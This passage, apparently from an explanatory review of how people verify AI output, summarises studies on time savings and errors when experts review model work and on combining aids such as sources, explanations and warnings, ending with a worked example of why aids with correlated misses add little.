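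Lijo also discusses a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that measured both time and errors. Consultants with an AI model were 25% faster on tasks the model did well. On a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities, they were also faster, but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. One would expect this if people checked too little, although the experiment did not vary how they checked.

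The time experts spend reviewing AI output limits how much time AI can save them. OpenAI announced that models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, about 100 times faster than experts. When an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures, the work goes between 1.12 and 1.39 times faster with GPT-5. Lijo calculates that review would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output were right. An aid that shortened review without hiding errors would raise that limit.

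Evidence on particular aids is more limited. The trial of AI-written patches for code review measured time but not errors. Sarti and colleagues measured both with professional translators, but they had planted the errors they counted.

### Several aids at once

Products often show links, quotations and explanations together, but most experiments test one aid at a time. The few that combined them found that a second aid does not always help. Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation to sources undid most of the sources' benefit, and Si and colleagues found that adding one to Wikipedia paragraphs gave no gain over the paragraphs alone. People may read the explanation instead of the evidence.

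Other combinations look more promising. Warnings and suggested searches seemed to make tracked changes more useful in Laban and colleagues' experiment. Irons and colleagues suggest letting users choose among several kinds of support, but did not test this. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a review of ways to help people rate AI output, cites evidence that workflows with several visible steps can reduce blind acceptance but may lead people to reject good advice.

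A second aid helps most when it catches errors that the first misses. If each aid exposed half of all errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would expose 75%, but if they always missed the same errors, the second would add nothing. The town library's total of 60,000 visits is wrong because the spreadsheet has a duplicated June row. A link to the spreadsheet's total, the worked addition and a test that expects 60,000 would all repeat the mistake, because all three rely on that row. The council's review would expose it, because the council counted the visits separately.
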